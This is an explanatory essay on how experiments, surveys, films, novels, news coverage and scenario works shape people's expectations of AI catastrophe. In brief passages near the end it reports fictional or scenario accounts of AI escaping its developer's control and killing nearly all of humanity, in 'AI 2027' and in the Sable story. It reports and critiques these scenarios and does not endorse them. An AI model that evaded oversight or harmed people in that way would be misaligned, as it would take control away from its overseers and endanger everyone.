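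In a much smaller experiment, reading about social networks for AI agents did make people see AI as more of an existential threat and feel more anxious about it. *Exposure to the Concept of AI-Only Social Media (AOSM) Concept Increases Perception* tested 170 Americans shortly after the launch of Moltbook, a social network where AI agents talk to each other without people taking part. Some participants read a short article about such networks, and others read about uses of AI centred on people. Most of the effect came from heavy users of AI tools.

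The second article may have reassured its readers, in which case the gap between the groups overstates how frightening the first article was. If the groups were the same size, an experiment like this would reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 standard deviations or more, and it would be even less reliable for comparing heavy and light users. The finding about heavy users is still interesting because they have the most experience of AI causing no disaster. A new kind of behaviour may surprise them more because they know what ordinary chatbots do, but a larger study would first have to confirm the pattern.

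Experts may be harder to sway with vivid scenarios. Field surveyed people trained in machine learning using four texts, including an excerpt from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, which Field chose as a vivid and emotional scenario set in the near future. Readers responded to it much as others did to a WIRED article that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. Respondents found an excerpt by the AI researcher Stuart Russell the most convincing. One complained about "the usual dramatic narrativization of events", which suggests that a vivid style can put some experts off. With only about 22 readers per text, these comparisons are rough.

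### An hour at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports what an audience thought before and after an event at Harvard University on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, then spoke for 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, and took audience questions for 13 minutes. Kestin raised counterarguments, for example that language models might understand human values better than earlier systems because they learn from human writing.

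Survey respondents chose one of seven ranges for the chance that AI causes human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, assuming that companies develop AI largely unimpeded. About 180 people attended, and Kestin and Soares could match the two surveys for 89 of them.

Before the talk, these people's median answer was already in the 40–60% range. The median AI researcher gave 5% in answer to a similar ESPAI question, but that question didn't include the assumption about unimpeded development. After the talk, the median was in the 60–80% range. The mean rose less, from 50.5% to 56.9%, using the middle of each range. Of the 89 people, 54 didn't change their answer, 29 moved up and six moved down.

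The change depended on how much people said they already knew about the arguments.

| Earlier familiarity | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers have the most to learn from an introductory talk, so we would expect this pattern if the arguments persuaded people. The figure for experts comes from just two people who lowered their estimates. Before the talk, familiarity was not significantly related to worry, whereas in Field's survey people who knew the safety literature better tended to worry more. Most people with no interest in the danger presumably did not attend, which may have hidden any such relationship.

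The main weakness is the lack of a control group. People who answer the same question twice within about an hour may guess what the organisers hope to see, especially when one of them is the speaker. Anonymous voting reduces this pressure but doesn't remove it. A comparison group that answered the surveys before and after a talk on another subject would have shown how much people's answers change without the arguments. Kestin and Soares acknowledge the possible social pressure, the self-selected audience and the limits of studying a single event.

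Average confidence rose along with the estimates, from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale, and it rose most among people who had known little about the subject. Kestin and Soares think this shows that people really updated their beliefs. It could also mean that an hour with a persuasive speaker makes a difficult question seem more settled than it is.

### Fiction, repetition and probabilities

None of these experiments used a film or novel about AGI, and tests of fiction are harder to find than tests of news and arguments. The closest is *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI* (2025), which compared people who read stories about possible uses of AI in healthcare, people who also discussed the stories interactively, and a control group. All three groups then named harms the technology might cause.

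In the control group, three kinds of harm accounted for 79% of the answers: worse health, loss of services or benefits, and violations of privacy. The other groups gave more varied answers, as measured by Shannon entropy, which is higher when answers are spread more evenly over more categories. Entropy was 2.3 in the control group, 2.9 among people who only read the stories and 3.7 among those who also discussed them. These values correspond to answers spread evenly over about 5, 8 and 13 of the 17 possible kinds of harm. Political harms and violence made easier by technology came up only in the group that discussed the stories.

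This supports Tversky and Kahneman's view that scenarios help people think of possibilities, but a person can name more harms without considering any of them likely. The stories were also about healthcare and came with a task that encouraged reflection, so a thriller about a computer that murders people might affect people quite differently.

The experiments on AI measured opinions right after people had read or heard something, so the changes may have disappeared within days. None of them exposed people to the same message repeatedly over weeks or months, as the media can. Participants in the Zurich experiments had already lived through more than a year of news about ChatGPT, and even the control group had probably seen warnings of extinction, so these experiments measured the effect of five more headlines. Years of such headlines could have a much larger effect, or people could get used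 to them and stop reacting. People also choose what to watch and read outside an experiment.

Most of these studies used rating scales, which can't be converted into probabilities. One person might move from 2 to 3 on a five-point scale after raising an estimate from one in a million to one in 1,000, and another after raising it from 5% to 10%. The Harvard survey used percentage ranges, but the lowest, labelled "very unlikely or impossible", covered everything below 5%. Someone whose estimate rose from one in a million to 4% during the talk would have given the same answer before and after it.

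## Films, novels, news and written scenarios as sources of expectations

People encounter stories about intelligent machines over many years, often starting long before they use one. Researchers have studied this exposure mainly by cataloguing the stories and asking audiences about them. These methods reveal more about which futures people can imagine than about how much the stories change their estimates of how likely a catastrophe is.

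### What the stories contain

*Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (Cave and Dihal, 2019) surveys 300 fictional and nonfictional works and identifies four hopes about AI, each linked to a fear by the issue of control. For example, the hope that AI will give people power over others is paired with the fear that AI will turn against the people who use it.

*Scary Robots*, by Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, then surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,078 people in Britain about all eight ideas. In the table, "likely" means a score of 8 to 10 on a ten-point scale, and "unlikely" means 1 to 3.

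| What AI might do | Had heard of it | Likely | Unlikely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hope: let people live forever | 19% | 19% | 28% |
| Fear: make people more machine than human | 13% | 12% | 30% |
| Hope: make daily life easier | 53% | 48% | 5% |
| Fear: replace people in jobs and relationships | 55% | 35% | 12% |
| Hope: become the perfect friend | 16% | 18% | 26% |
| Fear: make people prefer AI to human company | 20% | 18% | 25% |
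| Hope: strengthen the military | 30% | 42% | 7% |
| Fear: let computers become more powerful than people | 44% | 30% | 16% |

The four ideas that most people had heard of were also the four that most people thought likely. Hearing about an idea may make it seem more likely, but most of these were milder ideas, which would be easier to believe anyway. The last row represents what Cave and Dihal call "uprising", but its statement doesn't mention rebellion. Someone could agree that computers will become more powerful than people and still expect them to stay helpful, so the 30% doesn't measure belief in a catastrophe.

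Most robot servants and assistants in popular films are loyal to their owners. In *Does cinema form the future of robotics?*, Saffari, Hosseini and colleagues (2021) examined 108 robots from 134 films, nearly all in English. They chose the films mostly for their popularity, and all had scores above 5 out of 10 on IMDb. Of the 59 robots that worked as servants or assistants, 49 were loyal. This count leaves out robots that worked as soldiers, including the killer robots of the Terminator films, so it doesn't show that most film robots are harmless.

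*Stop Making Unscientific AGI Performance Claims* (Altmeyer, Demetriou and colleagues, 2024) cites a study by Saffari and colleagues for a common plot in which superior machines threaten humanity. The study describes rebellion as a recurring theme but doesn't report how many of the films use it.

### Why plots favour some futures

The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*, which draws on four workshops held in 2017 and 2018, gives several reasons why the same few stories about AI recur. Film and television need bodies on the screen, so the AI often becomes a robot that an actor can play. A story about a perfect world is dull because it lacks the conflict that holds people's attention. Studios also prefer to finance films that resemble earlier successes.

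Films need heroes who have a chance of winning. In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked when anyone had last seen a film in which humanity suddenly dies out without warning and is not replaced by another civilisation. He thought this might be much more probable than heroes fighting off an army of robots, but less fun to watch.

These storytelling requirements exclude most of the futures that forecasters argue about. The decades of gradual adoption that Narayanan and Kapoor describe have no climax, the end of most disease has no villain, and the extinction that Yudkowsky and Soares expect has no survivors. The requirements favor disasters that are big enough to be exciting and slow enough for people to fight. The number of films about robot wars is therefore evidence of what people enjoy watching, but very little evidence of how likely such a war is.

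Novelists have more freedom. E. M. Forster's *The Machine Stops* describes a society that depends on a vast machine with no humanlike body, and Iain M. Banks's Culture novels imagine benevolent AIs that govern a civilisation. But news editors are short of time, so they choose pictures that readers will recognise. The Royal Society found that many British news outlets illustrated stories about AI safety with the Terminator. Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI* quotes a similar recollection from Emilia Javorsky of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on dangers from technology. She recalls that every early article about the institute's work on AI risk had a Terminator in it.

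### What people imagine and what they expect

In *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) separated the futures people can imagine from the ones they think likely. They interviewed 60 undergraduates in Budapest who were not studying science, technology, engineering or mathematics, half in 2021–22 and half in 2024–25, after the release of ChatGPT. They asked each student to imagine a very bad and a very good future with AI and robots, however improbable, and asked separately what the student expected to happen.

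Only 15 of the students said they liked science fiction, but 50 mentioned it without prompting. About a third used a film as shorthand for a bad future, including one who answered "Like the Matrix!" Some knew the plots only from jokes and conversation. The students' descriptions of good futures were shorter and vaguer, and mentioned better health care or robots that wash the dishes. More than half said the bad future was easier to talk about. Vicsek and Pinter call this difference an "imagination gap".

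The students mostly didn't expect the disasters they could easily picture. Two considered science fiction highly realistic, six considered it entirely unrealistic, and most of the rest thought it exaggerated real problems. They typically placed the worst futures 100 to 200 years away and thought a moderately good future, in which machines make life easier, was more achievable. A person can therefore vividly imagine a catastrophe and still consider it unlikely. The students largely didn't imagine or expect extremely good outcomes, such as a transformation of human welfare. The good futures they pictured involved smaller improvements, such as a robot that cleans the house.

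Vicsek and Pinter attribute the imagination gap to a shortage of positive stories. This is plausible, but good futures may also be harder to describe because they require working out how people would live in a much better society, while a disaster needs only one thing to go badly wrong. The study had no comparison group that had grown up without films about dangerous AI.

Seven of the eight students who said science fiction had not influenced them also brought it up unprompted. This is weak evidence that they underestimated its influence, because films are also a convenient way to explain an idea to an interviewer. Students in the second group relied less on films and more on their own use of AI. Some thought rapid progress made the films look more realistic, while others thought using the tools showed how exaggerated the films were.

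### Why viewing surveys can't settle the matter

Brewer, Bingaman and Paintsil (2022), in *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, found that people who watched more science fiction tended to support AI more, the opposite of what we might expect if frightening films turned people against it. Young and Carpenter (2018), however, found that viewers had more reservations about robots. *The Social Impact of AI and Robot Representations in Science Fiction*, a review of research published up to 2025, concludes that the effects on the public are complex and depend heavily on context.

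Neither correlation measures the films' effect, because people choose what to watch. Suppose half the population are technology enthusiasts, of whom 60% watch science fiction and 80% support AI. Among everyone else, 20% watch it and 40% support AI. Even if watching has no effect on anyone's opinion, support will be 70% among viewers and 53% among non-viewers, because a larger share of viewers are enthusiasts. If the films reduced support among viewers by ten points, viewers would still be more supportive than non-viewers, and a survey would wrongly suggest that the films had increased support.

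Researchers can adjust for age, education and general interest in technology, but only if they have measured these factors well. Following the same people over time would help more. A question about how often someone watches "science fiction" also groups cheerful stories with terrifying ones.

Support for AI isn't a good guide to expectations of catastrophe. *Media Messages and U.S. Public Opinion about Artificial Intelligence* reports that more than half of Americans worried that AI might eventually threaten humanity's existence, but only a small percentage thought it would do more harm than good. These answers are consistent if people think extinction is possible but unlikely.

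### Generalizing from fictional evidence

People can reason badly from a film even if they don't believe it. Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* describes this mistake, which is drawing conclusions about the real world from things a writer invented for a story. Yudkowsky had introduced the term in a 2003 talk, according to LessWrong's *Generalization from fictional evidence*.

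One problem with stories is that they can't express uncertainty. A novelist has to choose one possibility and add details to bring it to life, rather than giving several possibilities a probability each, as a forecaster can. Yudkowsky illustrated this with a parody in which the hero's weapon is a titanium sword with 30% probability and an iron crowbar with 20%.

Starting from a film also skips the hardest part of forecasting, which is deciding which possibilities deserve attention. Yudkowsky compares the plot of *The Matrix* to a claim that needs 100 bits of evidence. Each bit halves the number of possibilities, so 98 bits would narrow 2¹⁰⁰ possibilities down to four. Choosing among those four takes only two more. Someone who opens a discussion by asking whether the future will be like *The Matrix* has singled out one possibility without any of that evidence. Even if everyone concludes that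 it won't be, they have spent their time discussing robot armies rather than other ways AI could turn out.

People may also treat a film as a precedent, citing the nuclear war that follows the building of a very capable AI in *The Terminator* as if it had happened in another country. Yudkowsky admits to a similar mistake. In a discussion of brain implants, someone cited a character from a Vernor Vinge novel who had them but didn't seem very powerful. Yudkowsky objected that the character had lost most of his hardware, and only then remembered that the character was fictional.

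*Machine Learning in Contemporary Science Fiction* (2024) defends fiction as a way to bring fears into public debate, where people can dismiss the unfounded ones and reconsider some that seemed far-fetched. This is compatible with Yudkowsky's argument if people use stories to find possibilities and other evidence to judge them. That may be difficult with AGI. Drezner argues in *Why Science Fiction Informs How People Think About Science Facts* that experts and ordinary citizens both turn to fictional examples because history has so few real examples of events that could end the world.

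### Three claims about the effect of fiction

Some writers argue that fiction makes catastrophe seem too likely. *Why the Endless Techno-Apocalyptica in Modern Sci-Fi?* (2022) argues that constant dystopias make heavy regulation based on hypothetical worst cases more likely. Some legal scholars apply this argument to proposals to pause AI development or license advanced systems. Citing social science research, they argue that decades of films about murderous machines have encouraged people to see AI negatively. They warn that a pause might be hard to lift, because people tend to favour the status quo, and that licensing might stifle innovation. In their view, policymakers should account for the distorting influence of science fiction before making decisions.

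The best evidence for this claim is indirect. In Carroll's 1978 experiments, imagining an election result made it seem more likely, and a film shows its audience much of what they would otherwise have to imagine. But the viewing surveys have conflicting results, and the Budapest students discounted most of what they had seen. The legal argument also doesn't show that a pause would be a mistake, even if films have increased support for one. That depends on the risks and costs. And a preference for the status quo could equally make people too willing to let development continue.

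A second claim is that fiction makes real dangers easy to dismiss. Vicsek and Pinter suggest people may reject serious concerns because they resemble film plots. A few of their students had become more positive about AI in reaction to films they found too negative. Placing the danger a century or two away also makes it less urgent. A picture of the Terminator above an article on AI safety could also lead readers to dismiss the subject as entertainment. None of this evidence shows how often people dismiss a warning because it resembles fiction.

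The first two claims predict opposite changes, so a study that reports only an average could miss both changes. If a film raised one viewer's estimate of the probability of catastrophe from 4% to 8% and lowered another's from 4% to zero, their average would stay at 4%.

The third claim is that stories make people watch for the wrong scenario. In the *Scary Robots* survey, 25% of those who described AI in their own words mentioned robots, although much AI has no body. Officials also borrow from fiction. Yadav reports in *Science Fiction as the Blueprint* that the European Parliament recommended treating Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics as directed at the people who design, produce and operate robots. Asimov invented the laws for his stories, many of which are about how the laws go wrong. Kanta Dihal, quoted in the University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL*, called them "a storytelling device"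 and found it slightly terrifying that a US Navy report had referred to them.

People who make this third claim disagree about which scenario deserves attention. The Royal Society worries that depictions of humanoid robots distract from biased decisions and threats to privacy, while Yudkowsky worries that they distract from a superintelligence that could win without a long war. News and social media may add to the problem. Altmeyer and colleagues cite research by Neri and Cozman, who found that warnings from prominent figures such as Stephen Hawking spread widely on social media, but news of actual harms, such as a death in a Tesla on autopilot, did not.

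The third claim has the most direct support, because it requires only that stories affect what people picture, and the interviews are good evidence that they do. It is less clear whether picturing robot wars makes people neglect other dangers. In the Zurich headline experiments, reading about extinction did not reduce concern about present harms, but those experiments used news rather than fiction and didn't test which kind of AI catastrophe readers had in mind.

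Some organisations have tried to encourage different stories. The Future of Life Institute runs competitions in which teams imagine good futures with AI. For *Stories for the Future 2024* (2025), Stanford's AI institute, HAI, brought film-makers and researchers together to write scenes that included AI but weren't about AI as a threat or a person. Such projects could help with the imagination gap, but stories written to inspire hope are no better a guide to probabilities than stories written to frighten.

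### Films about climate change and nuclear war

Researchers have measured the effects of some other disaster films more carefully. In *The Day After Tomorrow* (2004), global warming triggers a sudden ice age. Anthony Leiserowitz surveyed Americans a few weeks after its release and found that 83% of those who had seen the film were somewhat or very concerned about global warming, compared with 72% of those who hadn't. People who were already concerned may have been more likely to see it, but about half the viewers said the film had made them more worried. Only about one adult in ten had seen it, so even if the film caused the whole 11-point difference, it would have raised national concern by only about one point.

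In *Does Tomorrow Ever Come?* (2006), Thomas Lowe and colleagues found that British viewers of the same film were more concerned about climate change and more motivated to act after seeing it, but thought climate change was less likely to cause extreme events. If films about AI have the same effect, polls that ask only how worried people are could give the wrong idea of how likely they think a catastrophe is.

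About 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on the United States, when it aired in November 1983. Stanley Feldman and Lee Sigelman interviewed the same people before and after the broadcast, which is a better design than comparing viewers with non-viewers once. They found that the film affected how much people thought about nuclear war more than their opinions on policy. Americans had lived with the threat for decades, so they may have learned little from one more account of it. Opinions about AGI are less settled and could be easier to change.

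A film can also matter through its effect on a single viewer. President Ronald Reagan saw *The Day After* before the broadcast and wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed". The entry shows that the film affected him, but not that it changed any decision.

### Stories presented as forecast or argument

*AI 2027* and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* both tell detailed stories to support claims about the real world. A team led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo wrote *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. It describes an invented company whose AI systems take over more and more of its research, then splits into two endings. In one, the race with China continues and AI eventually kills nearly everyone. In the other, the company slows down and people keep control. In May 2025 the American vice president, JD Vance, said that he had read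 it.

Critics objected that the detail made the forecast look more rigorous than it was. A physicist who blogs as titotal examined the model behind the dates. One version assumed that the length of tasks AI can do would keep doubling, and that each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes five months, infinitely many doublings take 50 months in total. The model therefore predicts that AI will be able to do tasks of unlimited length by a fixed date, almost regardless of the length it can handle at the start. The project acknowledged some errors and revised its work.

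AI 2027 is a less certain forecast than its title suggests. A note added later explains that 2027 was the forecasters' most likely single year for AGI at publication, and that their median dates were somewhat later. Someone might give 2027 a 15% chance, more than any other year, and still think there is a 70% chance that AGI will come after it. When the project's estimates moved later, the Guardian reported in January 2026 that a leading expert had delayed the timeline for AI's possible destruction of humanity, which made an ordinary revision to an uncertain forecast look like the postponement of a scheduled event.

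Part of the story now looks more realistic, because the acceleration that METR found at Anthropic resembles the feedback that drives the plot. That acceleration doesn't show that either of the two endings is likely, or which is more likely.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* became a bestseller after its publication in September 2025. In it, Yudkowsky and Soares tell the story of Sable, an AI that escapes its developer's control and eventually wipes out humanity. They present the story as one possibility rather than a prediction. Scott Alexander, who helped to write *AI 2027*, criticised the story in a review for relying on a sudden technical advance that makes Sable far more capable. Whether such an advance will happen is one of the main points in dispute.

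Both works tell one story, but *AI 2027* treats both the date and the ending as uncertain. Yudkowsky and Soares are unsure about the route and the date but confident about the ending if anyone builds superintelligence with current methods. Finding a flaw in Sable's plan doesn't refute their argument, because they claim that a superintelligence would have many other options. They still have to defend that claim separately from the story.

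The details of *AI 2027* are also a poor test of its general warning. A story with so many details is almost certain to get some wrong. *AI 2027* could be wrong about most of them and still be right that AI will soon transform AI research. If 2027 passes without AGI, that will be evidence against the shortest forecasts, but it will be little evidence of what would happen if AGI came in 2032.
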